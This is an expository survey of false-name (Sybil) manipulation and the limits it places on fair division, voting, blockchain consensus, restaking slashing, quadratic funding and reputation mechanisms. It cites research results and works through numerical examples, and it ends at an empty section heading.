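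Newcomers often add to what a group produces. In *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, Sprumont (1990) studied groups that produce more as they grow. His schemes specify what each member of every possible group receives, and no member's payoff falls when the group gets larger. *Population monotonic solutions on convex games* gives the Shapley value as one such rule when newcomers add at least as much to a large group as to a small one. The Shapley value pays each member her average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. If a team of n equals produces n² units, each member gets n, so everyone gains when another worker joins.

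Such schemes do not always exist. *Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024) recounts Sprumont's result that none exists for a market with at least two buyers and two sellers in which every buyer-seller pair could gain from trade. Suppose each seller owns a left glove, each buyer owns a right glove, and a pair of gloves is worth 1. When a second buyer joins one seller and one buyer, the total stays at 1 and no payoff may fall, so the newcomer gets nothing. Either buyer could have been the newcomer, so both get nothing, and the seller must already have had the whole 1 when there was only one buyer. The same argument with a second seller gives the whole 1 to the buyer, which is a contradiction.

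A false name brings neither a glove nor any labour, so the case that matters for false names is the fixed supply.

### Public choices

In a public choice, such as setting a tax rate, one outcome applies to everyone. Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, proved that any anonymous, strategy-proof and population-monotonic rule for public choices is also false-name-proof.

Suppose a voter casts one insincere ballot and several false ones. Strategy-proofness means she would do at least as well if she made the first ballot sincere and left the others unchanged. Population monotonicity means she would then do at least as well without the false ballots, because they count as arrivals and no arrival benefits a voter already present. Anonymity means it doesn't matter which of her names she uses.

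Bu also proved the converse for voters who have no ties in their preferences. If nobody gains from false ballots, then nobody gains from a stranger's arrival, since a voter who did could have cast the stranger's ballot herself. When voters have ties, a rule can give nobody a reason to cheat and still not be anonymous. For example, if everyone were indifferent between two outcomes, the rule could choose between them based on the names on the list.

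*False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2024) characterizes quota rules that illustrate this. At the library, where one request is enough to acquire a book, a newcomer changes the outcome only by requesting a book that no existing member wanted. At the club, where one objection is enough to reject a candidate, a newcomer changes the outcome only by rejecting someone whom every existing member wanted. Under majority voting, a newcomer can make the losing side win, so that side has an incentive to invent one.

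### Private shares

Equal division of a private good meets all three of Bu's conditions, but it is not false-name-proof.

Bu's argument fails for division because each new name receives its own share, which a false ballot does not. Population monotonicity limits only the shares of those already present. When the third person joins Ana and Max, Ana's share falls from 38% to 25%, as the requirement demands. But if the third person is a false name that Ana created, she controls both shares, which total 50%.

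The missing requirement is entry-proofness, which means that creating a new agent never raises the combined share of the creator and the newcomer. It applies whether the newcomer is an invented name or a real new mind, and it does not settle whether the newcomer deserves a share.

Equal division fails this test whenever there is more than one agent. With n agents, the creator starts with a share of 1/n, and after she makes one copy her lineage has 2/(n + 1), which is larger when n > 1. With ten agents, a single copy raises the lineage's share from 10% to 18.2%, and the other nine lose what the lineage gains. So no rule can combine equal treatment, full distribution and entry-proofness when n > 1.

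Suppose we keep equal treatment and entry-proofness but give up full distribution. If each of n agents receives s(n), an agent who creates one copy of herself would receive 2s(n + 1) in total, which must not exceed s(n). Each agent's share must therefore at least halve with every arrival. A lone agent can receive at most the whole amount, so each of n agents can receive at most 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of it, and all of them together at most n/2ⁿ⁻¹.

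| Agents | Largest possible share for each | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.004% |

Ten agents can receive at most 10/512 of the whole.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove the same bound for rewards that players share under free identities, and show that the halving rule attains it. In their model, all players value the reward equally, and the extra identities belong to one person who adds up the proceeds. Entry-proofness also concerns the combined proceeds of creator and newcomer, so the same inequality follows even if the newcomer is a separate being. For a prize that cannot be divided, they give each of n identities a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of winning. With ten identities, the prize goes unawarded about 98% of the time.

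Under the halving rule, a participant who adds a second name receives the same total, but everyone else receives half as much. A participant who wants to hurt the others can therefore do so without losing anything. Any small cost per identity would make adding a second name leave its owner worse off. Shares that fall by more than half with each new name would do the same, but payouts would be even smaller.

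Sharing a cost by head is also vulnerable to false names, although the other participants may benefit from them. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna consider a facility that costs 1 and can exclude people who don't pay. The mechanism drops anyone unwilling to pay an equal share and divides the cost again among those who remain. Suppose one person values access at slightly more than 1, and two others value it at slightly less than 1/3. An equal share for three is 1/3, so the two drop out and the first person pays the full cost. If she instead poses as two people offering 1/4 each, the cost is split among four names and she pays only 1/2. The other two also gain, because they now get access for 1/4 each.

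### When identities cost something

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna start from any game that treats its players alike and let each player choose how many identities to enter and how each one plays. A player's payoff is the sum of her identities' payoffs minus the cost of those identities, which may depend on how many the other players hold. For example, if players buy accounts from a dealer, heavy demand may raise the price. A game that is false-name-proof when identities are free remains so whatever they cost.

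Equal division is safe if each extra identity costs at least the gain from the first copy, which is (n − 1)/(n(n + 1)) of the pie. For ten people this is 8.2% of the pie, compared with an honest share of 10%. In larger groups the required cost approaches the honest share.

A designer who knows that an identity costs c can give out more than the halving rule does. The condition becomes 2s(n + 1) − c ≤ s(n), and the largest shares that satisfy it are c + (1 − c)/2ⁿ⁻¹. If an identity costs 1% of the pie, ten people can safely receive 1.2% each, or 12% in total. In a large group, the largest safe share is roughly c.

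If the organiser divides equally anyway and identities are cheap, participants compete by creating copies of themselves. Suppose ten lineages share a pie per head and each identity costs 0.0001 of the pie. If nine of them stay single, the tenth does best with 291 identities, which bring it 97% of the pie for less than 3% in costs. The others then gain by copying too.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna derive the equilibrium, in which each player makes about (n − 1)/(cn²) identities when the pie is 1. If that number isn't whole, the players randomize between the whole numbers on either side. For the ten lineages it is exactly 900, which makes 9,000 heads in total. Each lineage still receives a tenth of the pie but has spent 9% of the pie on copying, so it keeps 1%. Together the lineages have spent 90% of the pie on copying.

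Cheaper identities don't reduce this waste. If the cost of a copy halves, each lineage makes 1,800 copies and spends the same total. The fraction of the pie spent on copying is (n − 1)/n, which depends only on the number of lineages. At the original cost, each head receives about 0.011% of the pie, barely more than the 0.01% it cost to make. The calculation assumes that every lineage can pay for its copies in advance. A lineage that could afford only a few would end up with almost nothing.

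The contest is wasteful, but for ten lineages the halving rule is worse. It leaves each of them 0.2% of the pie, compared with 1% after the contest. When copying is unrestricted and has a small cost, the halving rule leaves participants better off only if there are six or fewer. With seven or more, they would do better to copy, even after paying for it.

### Identities that act on their own

A false name normally does what its owner wants. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also consider a player who can bind her identities to act as independent rational agents. She might do this through a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out its terms automatically, or by delegating to an AI system. Each player first commits to how many such identities she will use. Everyone then sees the total number of identities, but not which ones belong together, and the identities play the game.

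This can make false names profitable where they otherwise would not be. Suppose several sellers offer the same good, and the profit on each unit is 10 minus the total number of units sold. A seller gains nothing from ordinary false names, because the price depends only on the total. In equilibrium with eleven sellers, each sells 0.83 units and earns 0.69.

Now one of them commits to eleven independent sellers, at a cost of 0.001 each. With her ten rivals, that makes 21 sellers, and each sells 0.45 units and earns 0.21. Her eleven earn about 2.26 in total after costs, more than three times what she made alone, because her rivals expect a crowded market and cut their sales by almost half. If she controlled all eleven herself, she would want to cut her own sales once the rivals had cut theirs, and they would know it. Independent sellers have no such incentive, so the rivals can expect all eleven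 to keep selling.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that few games withstand this. If identities are nearly free and a symmetric game gives nobody a reason to commit extra ones, the combined payoff of n players is at most on the order of n/2ⁿ. This is again the halving bound, up to a constant factor. Their bound also includes a term that grows with the cost of identities, so the limit is this severe only when that cost is negligible.

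A mind that copies itself may make this kind of commitment without a contract, because its copies might have interests of their own. A copy's presence can change how everyone else behaves even if the original does not control what the copy does.

### Cutting a cake

So far every unit of the good has been alike, but in cake cutting people want different parts of it. Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, use the example of a computer that research groups can book between 9am and 5pm. A group with a deadline could ask colleagues without deadlines to apply as well and hand over their slots.

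In their model, each participant wants some part of the day, values every minute of it equally and has no use for the rest. They prove that no false-name-proof rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee each of n identities at least 1/n of what it wants. The proof uses a flaw of equal division. If two people both want the whole day, one of them can invent a third and raise her share from a half to two thirds. The same step shows that no false-name-proof rule is both Pareto efficient and envy-free (no participant would rather have another's piece).

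Their alternative applies the halving rule to each part of the cake separately. A part that only one participant wants goes entirely to her. If k participants want a part, the organiser cuts it into 2ᵏ⁻¹ equal pieces, gives each of them one piece at random and leaves the rest unused.

Suppose group A wants the computer all day, B wants it from 11am and C wants it from 1pm. A gets the two hours before 11 alone, and A and B get one hour each between 11 and 1. The organiser cuts the afternoon into four one-hour pieces, gives one to each group and leaves the last unused. A ends up with four hours, B with two and C with one. If C invents a fourth group that also wants the afternoon, the organiser cuts the afternoon into eight half-hours instead. C gets two of them, one for each name, and so still has one hour.

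The rule wastes little here because the groups want different times. If everyone wants the whole day, the rule uses only n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of it. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof and envy-free rule has a better worst case, but leave open whether a rule that permits envy could improve on it.

Eight years later Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, who wrote that they knew of no earlier work on false names in cake cutting, reached the same limit for any truthful rule that treats identities symmetrically. This answers the open question only for symmetric rules. Their own rule handles much more general tastes. It relies on a theorem that a cake can always be cut into n pieces that every participant values at exactly 1/n, though the theorem gives no method for finding the cut. The organiser deals these pieces out at random with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹ and otherwise gives nobody anything.

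Tsuruta and colleagues also offer a way to allocate the whole cake. Suppose a person can enter under many names but collect under only one, perhaps because she must deal with the organiser directly to get her slot. The organiser can then divide each part equally among all who want it. An extra name only makes the pieces smaller, including the one its owner collects. The rule is envy-free and Pareto efficient. It protects against invented colleagues but not against copies, since each copy could collect its own piece.

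### Who pays for a newcomer

The conflict remains even when members' shares are unequal. Suppose ten members share a whole pie, and the organiser can't tell which of them created an eleventh. If the newcomer receives a share t, each of the ten must lose at least t, because any of them might be the creator and would otherwise profit. Together they lose at least 10t, but the newcomer receives only t, so at least 9t is left undistributed. If the organiser has to hand out the whole pie, t must be zero.

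That leaves three ways out. The table compares them with equal division when one of ten members makes a copy.

| Rule | Creator | Copy | Each other member | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 |
| Creator pays | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Seniority | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| Halving | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

If a copy's share comes out of its creator's, the lineage keeps its 10% however large it grows. Inheritance law has a similar arrangement called division per stirpes, in which the children of a dead heir share the portion their parent would have received. The organiser must know who created whom, or a cheat can present her copy as a stranger. One remedy is to admit newcomers only if an existing member agrees to share her portion with them, but then a genuine stranger whom nobody will sponsor gets nothing. The rule also abandons Thomson's idea that everybody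 should contribute to a newcomer's support. It treats people unequally because of their origins, since a copy from a lineage of 900 would receive a nine-hundredth of what a member without copies receives.

Allocating by seniority requires knowing only who came first, not their lineages. For the computer, the group that logged in earliest could choose its hours, then the next group, and so on. Tsuruta and colleagues note that this rule is false-name-proof and Pareto efficient as long as nobody can manipulate the order. A second account chooses later, so it can only get hours that its owner's first account could have taken. The rule isn't envy-free, because a group that wants the whole day may leave nothing for the others.

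Strict seniority is harsh when everyone wants the same thing. If a rule pays out everything and is entry-proof from the beginning, the first two arrivals can split the total in any proportion, and everyone after them gets nothing. In practice an organiser might set a cut-off date, as the table assumes, and divide equally among those who registered before it. People then have a reason to open as many accounts as they can beforehand.

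Waste treats all participants alike and requires no knowledge about them. The organiser can spend the unused part instead of destroying it, but only on something the participants don't value. If it pays for a park they all enjoy, an extra name under the halving rule leaves its owner's total share unchanged and enlarges the park fund, so she gains by adding it. To prevent this, the shares would have to fall even faster as names are added.

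## Counting costly resources instead of identities

Dividing by claims or by head works when somebody can verify the claims or count the heads, but an open computer network often has nobody to do either. Its members can still ask each newcomer to prove that it controls something costly, such as a working computer. Douceur examined how much such proofs can establish.

### What a resource test can show

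A machine has three possible sources of information about an unfamiliar identity: a trusted agency, its own tests, and the claims of other identities. Douceur asks what a machine can learn without a trusted agency. His model makes this easier for honest machines by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a known time and that nobody can block it.

Two identities can prove that they belong to different machines only by doing something that one machine could not do alone. Douceur describes three tests of this kind. The tester can ask for replies and accept only those that arrive within a short interval. It can send each identity a large file that can't be compressed and later ask for random excerpts. Or it can give each identity its own puzzle that takes many guesses to solve and one step to check, and require a solution before a deadline.

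Suppose the weakest honest machine needs a minute to solve a puzzle, so the tester allows a minute. A machine that is fifty times faster can solve fifty puzzles in that time and pass as fifty machines. The tester can't make the puzzle harder without shutting out the weakest honest machine. In general, a cheat with k times the resources of the weakest honest member can present up to k identities.

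The tester must also test all identities at once. If it examines newcomers one at a time, a single machine can solve puzzles under any number of names in turn. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts, and a cheat would have to keep every file. But the files must fill most of each honest machine's storage for the test to work, so Douceur suggests using data that is worth storing anyway.

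Relying on existing identities to vouch for new ones brings further problems. Suppose a network accepts any identity that ten accepted identities vouch for. Three cheating machines with the combined resources of thirteen weak ones can get ten identities accepted, and those ten can then vouch for any number of false ones. Ten cheating machines can do the same, however weak they are.

Honest machines also have to coordinate when they test newcomers. If 100 of them test at different times, one weak machine can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with ten identities, each with ten honest vouchers. With puzzles, a machine can answer many testers at once by combining their puzzles into one. Douceur shows how a tester can catch a cheat who uses this shortcut to answer for several identities. Storage tests probably can't be combined, because space that holds one tester's file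 can't hold another's.

Resource tests work only if all machines have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and an identity needs more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

A certifying agency would avoid these problems, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that the agency issues only one identity to each entity. In practice this requires a manual or in-person check, and the agency must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Some systems depend on an agency without making this explicit. One storage network in Douceur's examples derived each machine's identity from its internet address, so it depended on whoever allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to the storage network,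 would have removed much of that protection.

### Agreement among strangers

The cheats Douceur describes use many identities to undermine backup copies and divided tasks. Members of a blockchain have a harder job because they must all agree on a single record of transactions. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) studies when this is possible if the protocol doesn't know who is taking part, participants come and go, and each can use any number of identities.

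The basic test case is Byzantine agreement. Each participant starts with a 0 or a 1. Every honest participant must eventually give an answer, and all honest answers must match. If everyone started with the same value, that value must be the answer. The other participants, called Byzantine, may do anything.

Their Proposition 3.1 states that no protocol can solve this problem when identities are free and nothing limits participants' resources, however small the fraction of Byzantine participants. The proof compares three situations that some honest participants can't tell apart. Take ten machines:

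- In the first situation, nine honest machines start with 0. The tenth is a cheat that also received a 0 but ignores it and imitates nine invented machines that start with 1. Since all ten really started with 0, the honest machines must answer 0.
- In the second, one honest machine, call it M, starts with 0, and eight other honest machines start with 1. The cheat imitates eight machines that start with 0 and one that starts with 1. M again sees nine names on each side, including its own, and receives exactly the same messages as before. It must answer 0, so the other honest machines must too.
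- In the third, everyone starts with 1, but M is now a second cheat that behaves as it did in the second situation. The eight honest machines receive the same messages as in the second situation, so they answer 0. They should have answered 1.

Adding machines can make the two cheaters an arbitrarily small fraction of the total. The result holds even if everyone knows the number of participants, all of them stay online, and messages always arrive on time. It also holds for randomized protocols, unless they are allowed to fail fairly often. Earlier work had shown that an unknown number of participants can reach agreement when each has one identity, so the free identities cause the failure.

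A protocol therefore has to limit what each participant can do according to how much of some scarce resource they hold. Douceur wanted to use resource tests to count separate machines, but this fails when machines have unequal resources. A blockchain can instead count the resources themselves, without knowing how many machines there are.

### How work and stake become influence

Under Bitcoin's proof of work, influence is proportional to computing power. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden model proof of work as a lottery. In each period, a participant with b units of computing power receives b random numbers and keeps the smallest. If that number is small enough, she can add a block to the record. A participant with five units has the same chance of adding a block whether she uses one name or splits the units among five, because she gets five draws either way.

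Proof of stake uses the blockchain's own currency instead. Participants lock up coins and receive the right to propose or approve blocks in proportion to the amount. The blockchain records these amounts, so honest participants can ignore proposals from anyone who has no right to make them. Proportional weights are the natural choice in both systems because other weights would reward participants for splitting or merging their holdings.

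Limiting resources does not restore everything that a fixed membership allows. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call a setting fully permissionless if the protocol has no information about who is currently taking part. Their Theorem 6.1 shows that in this setting, every deterministic protocol (one without randomness) for Byzantine agreement can run forever without the honest participants reaching an answer. This is true even if messages between honest participants arrive on time, dishonest participants hold only a tiny share of the resources, and they can misbehave only by crashing or sending messages late.

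A result about fixed groups gives some intuition. If f members may be faulty, agreement can take f + 1 rounds of messages. In an open network, there is no limit on how many faulty members can arrive over time, even if each holds few resources, so no fixed number of rounds is enough. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point out that this is not yet a proof, because a protocol might always finish, but with no fixed deadline. Their full argument rules that out too.

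Bitcoin avoids the theorem by using a randomized protocol. The protocol can make the probability of a lasting disagreement arbitrarily small, as long as dishonest participants hold less than half of the computing power and messages arrive on time.

A protocol can do better if it has a list of accounts with locked coins. The table shows when deterministic agreement is possible in three settings. We call delays unpredictable if messages may take any length of time until some unknown moment, after which they arrive promptly.

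| Setting | Who takes part | Example | Messages always on time | Unpredictable delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Unknown | Bitcoin | Impossible | Impossible |
| Dynamically available | Some of the listed accounts | Ouroboros | Possible if cheats hold under half of the resources and can only crash or delay messages | Impossible |
| Quasi-permissionless | All honest listed accounts | Algorand | Possible if cheats hold under half | Possible if cheats hold under a third |

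The list helps because the protocol can ignore every account that had no coins at the start, which limits the number of possible cheaters. But when delays are unpredictable, participants can't tell whether silent account holders have left or their messages are late. If the protocol waits for them, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, two groups may reach different answers. Even protocols that use chance can fail this way when nobody cheats. In *Byzantine Generals in the Permissionless Setting* (2021), Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden had already proved this for proof of work, where nobody knows how much computing power is in use.

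Proof of stake has its own weakness because the record determines who can influence it. In a long-range attack, an attacker buys old cryptographic keys from people who have sold their coins. The keys are worthless to the sellers, but the attacker can use them to sign an alternative history in which those people still hold the coins. This resembles the reuse that defeats Douceur's tests, since the same coins support two histories, one under their old owners and one under their new ones. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every proof-of-stake protocol is vulnerable to long-range attacks unless it uses cryptographic tools that depend on time, such as keys that expire.

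Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden disagree with those who regard proof of stake as closed in practice because nobody can join unless an existing holder sells them coins. They consider being unable to buy enough coins on an exchange about as unlikely as being unable to buy enough mining machines.

### Resources that last

Computing power and coins are both scarce, but Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, argue that scarcity alone doesn't keep influence from concentrating. They ask how much it costs to hold the influence of s separate participants for T periods. They prove that the cost stays small compared with s × T, as both numbers grow, if four conditions hold:

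- The owner can divide the resource among any number of identities.
- Influence is additive, meaning that it depends only on the total amount of the resource and not on how the owner divides it.
- The resource is reusable from one period to the next.
- The owner can transfer it between identities.

Suppose each participant needs one coin to take part. Someone who wants the influence of 100 participants for 1,000 days buys 100 coins once. If each participant had to use up one coin a day, the same influence would cost 100,000 coins. Maleki and colleagues assume that the cost of coordinating many identities also grows more slowly than the number of identities multiplied by the length of time.

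Coins locked up for proof of stake meet all four conditions, and so do mining machines. Electricity doesn't, because a miner has to buy more of it for every block. The result therefore covers only part of the cost of proof of work.

Maleki and colleagues connect their theorem to measured concentration in Bitcoin and Ethereum. The four largest mining pools have routinely controlled more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, and a single staking service, Lido, held about 30% of the coins staked on Ethereum in 2023. Maleki and colleagues suggest that new protocol rules won't fix this as long as the underlying resource keeps the four properties. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit Chen and colleagues' simpler one, that small miners join pools for a steady income.

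I think the theorem shows less than the title suggests. It counts only new spending, so it treats holding coins as free after the first day, although the owner gives up whatever the coins could have earned elsewhere, and that loss grows with time. It also leaves out the wear on machines. The theorem doesn't show that false names bring a discount, because 100 honest people with one coin each spend exactly as much as one person with 100 coins.

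Their alternative is a resource that each participant can supply only at a limited rate, can't pass to anyone else, and can't save for later. They call the source of such a resource a per-actor throughput channel. Examples are a person who answers questions live and a secure chip that can approve a limited number of actions per hour. Holding the influence of s participants for T periods costs at least in proportion to s × T. Extra names don't add influence. Against 200 honest participants with one channel each, someone with 50 channels has 20% of the influence, whether she uses 400 names or 1,000.

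The limit has to apply to the person or the device, because a participant can get round a limit on accounts by opening more of them. This brings back Douceur's problem, since somebody has to establish that two channels are separate. For a secure chip, the manufacturer does this and in effect becomes the trusted agency. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that people can rent out devices, pay others to take part for them, or automate responses meant to come from a human. How quickly the guarantee weakens as this happens is an open question.

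### Reusing one stake for several services

Restaking systems let a participant who has locked up coins to secure a blockchain pledge the same coins to other services, such as bridges between blockchains, and earn extra rewards. If she attacks a service, the system confiscates some of her coins, which is called slashing. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies whether she can lose less by splitting her coins among several accounts.

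She can attack with all of her accounts or only some of them. Suppose a successful attack on a service takes 100 coins and she has 150. The table shows how many coins she loses under three slashing rules.

| What each attacking account loses | One account with 150 | 100 attack, 50 stay out | Three accounts with 50, all attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole stake | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Its stake minus the surplus | 100 | 100 | 0 |
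| The same fraction as every other attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If an attack needs 100 coins and an attacker uses 150, the surplus is 50. A rule that deducts the surplus from each account's loss takes 100 coins from her if she uses one account, but nothing if she splits her coins into three accounts of 50. If each attacking account instead loses a fraction of its coins equal to 100 divided by the total number of attacking coins, she loses 100 coins however she splits them.

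The common fraction also removes the gain from holding coins back when there is one service and attackers share the profit in proportion to the coins they use. An attacker who holds some back loses fewer coins but also gets a smaller share of the profit. If the attack is worth making at all, she does best by using all her coins.

This no longer holds when an attack targets several services that need different amounts. Someone who attacks two services loses the higher of the two fractions, and holding coins back changes both. In one example from Chitra and colleagues, an attacker with 1.5 coins cuts her loss from 1.40 to 1.36 by keeping 0.1 out of the attack, while the other attackers lose more. Holding coins back also reduces her share of the profit, which outweighs the saving unless the attack earns less in total than the attackers lose.

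Chitra and colleagues conclude that no slashing rule can remove both incentives in every network if it meets three conditions: splitting coins among accounts that act identically does not change the total loss, slashing leaves the attackers with no more than the amount needed for the attack, and no account loses more than its stake or receives a payment. The proof uses service profits and thresholds chosen to produce this result, so it shows only that some networks reward splitting.

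In random networks where all services are alike, splitting coins across accounts lowers the chance of a successful attack. When some services need many coins to attack and others few, splitting can raise that chance, because an attacker can match the size of each account to its target.

### Prices on ballots

A voting system can also charge for influence. Under quadratic voting, a voter who casts v votes on an issue pays v² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more, and the third 5 more. She buys votes until the next one would cost more than it is worth to her, so the number she casts reflects how much she cares. A rich voter can't dominate cheaply, since 100 votes cost 10,000 credits.

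With 100 accounts, a voter can buy one vote under each name and pay 100 credits in total. The system is designed to make each additional vote more expensive, and this rewards splitting for the same reason that the square-root rule does for miners.

Quadratic voting is not additive, so Maleki and colleagues exclude it from their theorem as a rule that deliberately penalises concentration. But breaking one of their four conditions does not by itself make influence hard to gain. If accounts are free, 10,000 credits buy 100 votes under one name and 10,000 votes when split evenly across 10,000 names.

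One possible fix is to charge a fee for each account. If the fee is 25 credits, a voter who wants 100 votes does best with twenty accounts that cast five votes each. She pays 1,000 credits, half in fees and half for the votes. In general, if the fee is c, a voter who wants many votes pays about 2√c per vote, so large buyers face a flat price instead of a quadratic one. With a fee of 25 credits, only voters who want seven votes or fewer still prefer a single account. To make one account the best choice for someone who wants 100 votes, the fee would have to be at least 5,000 credits, and a voter who wanted one vote would have to pay it too.

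Organisers can instead give each participant a free budget of credits. A voter with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one issue, and each extra account adds ten more. The system then needs the same identity checks as an ordinary election, for example through biometric credentials.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't prevent collusion. A voter who wants 100 votes saves 9,900 credits if she casts one herself and reimburses 99 other people for casting one each. She could pay each of them up to 100 credits on top of that without spending more than if she had cast all 100 votes herself.

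Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. A sponsor's fund tops up donations to public projects so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a single donation of 100 receives 100, with nothing from the fund. If 100 people give 1 each, the project receives 10,000, of which the fund pays 9,900. Because the formula favors projects with many donors, one person can increase a project's funding by splitting a donation across false identities.

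Suppose the fund holds 10,000 and cuts all top-ups in the same proportion when their total exceeds that amount. An honest project has fifty donors who give 4 each, which entitles it to a top-up of 9,800. A fraudster sends her own project 1 from each of 100 accounts, which entitles it to 9,900. The fund then pays her about 5,025 and the honest project about 4,975, and she also gets her own 100 back.

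Account fees protect quadratic funding less well than they protect quadratic voting, because a fraudster who donates to her own project gets the donation back. If she splits a donation of 1,000 evenly between two accounts instead of making it from one, the top-up rises from 0 to 1,000, which easily covers a fee of 50 per account.

The sponsor could also cap the donation counted from each account, say at 4. The top-up for k accounts is then 4k² − 4k, while the fees are 50k. With thirteen accounts she loses money, but with fifty she pays 2,500 in fees for a top-up of up to 9,800. Large frauds therefore remain profitable despite the fee, as long as the fund has enough money. Another fix is to reduce the top-up when the same accounts repeatedly support the same projects, but this also penalises real communities whose members share interests.

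Token giveaways run into the same difficulty when organisers want to favour small users. Suppose a giveaway awards each account tokens equal to the square root of its spending on a service. A user who spent 10,000 through one account receives 100 tokens, while a user who split the same spending evenly among 100 accounts receives 1,000. The organiser can keep the formula secret until the spending is over, but people who expect a giveaway may open extra accounts in advance. Some organisers remove suspicious accounts and publish how many they found, but this count misses undetected fakes and may include honest users.

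### Ballots that cost a little

When casting extra ballots takes no money or effort, Conitzer's theorem leaves only rules that depend on whether an alternative has any support, not how much. Wagman and Conitzer asked what becomes possible when each extra ballot takes some money or effort, such as the time needed to open another account.

Suppose there are two alternatives, winning is worth 1 to every voter, and each extra ballot costs 0.01. A rule can give each side an even chance at a tie and raise the leading side's chance by one percentage point for each ballot in its lead, so that a lead of 50 makes it certain to win. An extra ballot gains its owner at most 0.01, which is what it costs, so nobody profits from casting one. If 1,000 voters split 520 to 480, the majority wins with a probability of 90%. If 10,000 voters split in the same proportion, the lead is 400 ballots and the majority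 is certain to win.

A larger electorate helps because the lead that guarantees victory stays the same while the typical lead grows with the number of voters. Wagman and Conitzer characterise the best false-name-proof rule for two alternatives and prove that its probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the electorate grows. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the approach to arbitrary costs.

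The result is much weaker if voters can share the cost of extra ballots. Suppose fifty people on each side have voted, and one side's supporters jointly pay for another ballot. All fifty benefit, so their combined gain is fifty times the increase in their chance of winning. If a ballot costs 0.01, the rule must therefore limit that increase to 0.02 percentage points to keep the extra ballot from being profitable. The limit for the next ballot is slightly lower, because a side with 51 real supporters could split the cost 51 ways.

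Under any such rule that treats the two sides alike, a side with 100 supporters against 50 wins at most about 50.7% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands this kind of cost sharing, but its probability of choosing the majority's favourite stays relatively low even in large electorates. They derived a similar rule for three alternatives, but offer only bounds and computational methods for four or more.

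A rule of this kind also depends on how much the outcome matters to the most interested voter. If winning is worth 20 to one voter rather than 1, each extra ballot gains her 0.2 and costs 0.01, so she will buy as many as she needs. To deter her, the organiser has to cut the effect of each ballot to a twentieth of a percentage point. A side then needs a lead of 1,000 ballots to be certain of winning.

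## Limiting fake identities by who vouches for whom

Fees and puzzles burden honest members as well as cheats, and a cheat with enough money can still buy many identities. A community can also use the experience its members already have of one another. Ana can open a hundred accounts that praise each other, but she can't make strangers praise them.

An organiser can represent this information as a graph, with a point for each account and an arrow for each report that runs from the account that made it to the account it concerns. Each arrow has a number, such as a rating or an amount of work. A reputation mechanism is a function that computes a score for each account from this graph.

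### Why scores need a starting point

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman call such a function symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and not on the names. They prove that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones, such as a function that gives everybody the same score.

Suppose Bea has the highest score in a network of 1,000 accounts. Ana opens 1,000 new accounts, one for each member, and uses them to copy every report that the real members have made about each other. The graph now has two identical halves. Swapping them changes only the names, so a symmetric function must give the false Bea the same score as the real one. Ana therefore owns an account that ties for first place, although no real member has ever dealt with it. An observer could see that the halves are unconnected, but a symmetric function cannot distinguish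 the real half from the copy.

The remedy is to measure trust outward from a chosen starting account. The copied half then scores zero, because no arrow leads to it from that account. One such measure is maximum flow, which treats each arrow as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust and calculates how much could flow from the starting account to the account being scored. If honest accounts can pass 3 units of trust to Ana, a fake whose trust comes only through her can receive at most 3, even if she claims to trust it with 1,000.

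Maximum flow doesn't stop Ana from harming others. Suppose Carla receives 2 units through Ben and 2 through Ana, so she outranks Ana by 4 to 3. Without using a false name, Ana can withdraw her report and drop Carla to 2, below Ana's 3.

A starting point also gives power to whoever chooses it. If two members each use themselves as the starting point, they may score the same stranger differently. A newcomer whom nobody near the starting point knows scores zero, even if she is honest.

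*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts an older algorithm, EigenTrust, for AI agents that review each other's contributions to a shared knowledge base. The algorithm starts from a group of accounts that administrators have endorsed. In each round, every account passes a fraction 1 − ε of its trust to the accounts it rates well, in proportion to the ratings, and the remaining fraction ε returns to the endorsed group.

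Fakes can't create trust under this rule, but they can delay its return to honest accounts. If ε is 0.15, an account that receives 1 unit per round from honest accounts and passes its trust back to them has a score of 0.85. If it instead exchanges all its trust with one fake, its own score rises to about 3.1 and the two accounts together hold about 5.7. Adding more fakes doesn't raise that total.

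In Johnson's version, an account with no positive dealings also spreads its trust equally over every account on the list. If an endorsed account has no positive dealings, an attacker can collect more of its trust by adding more fake accounts. Johnson includes some basic defences, such as low voting weight for newcomers, but leaves the full analysis of Sybil attacks to later work.

### Scores that members can spend

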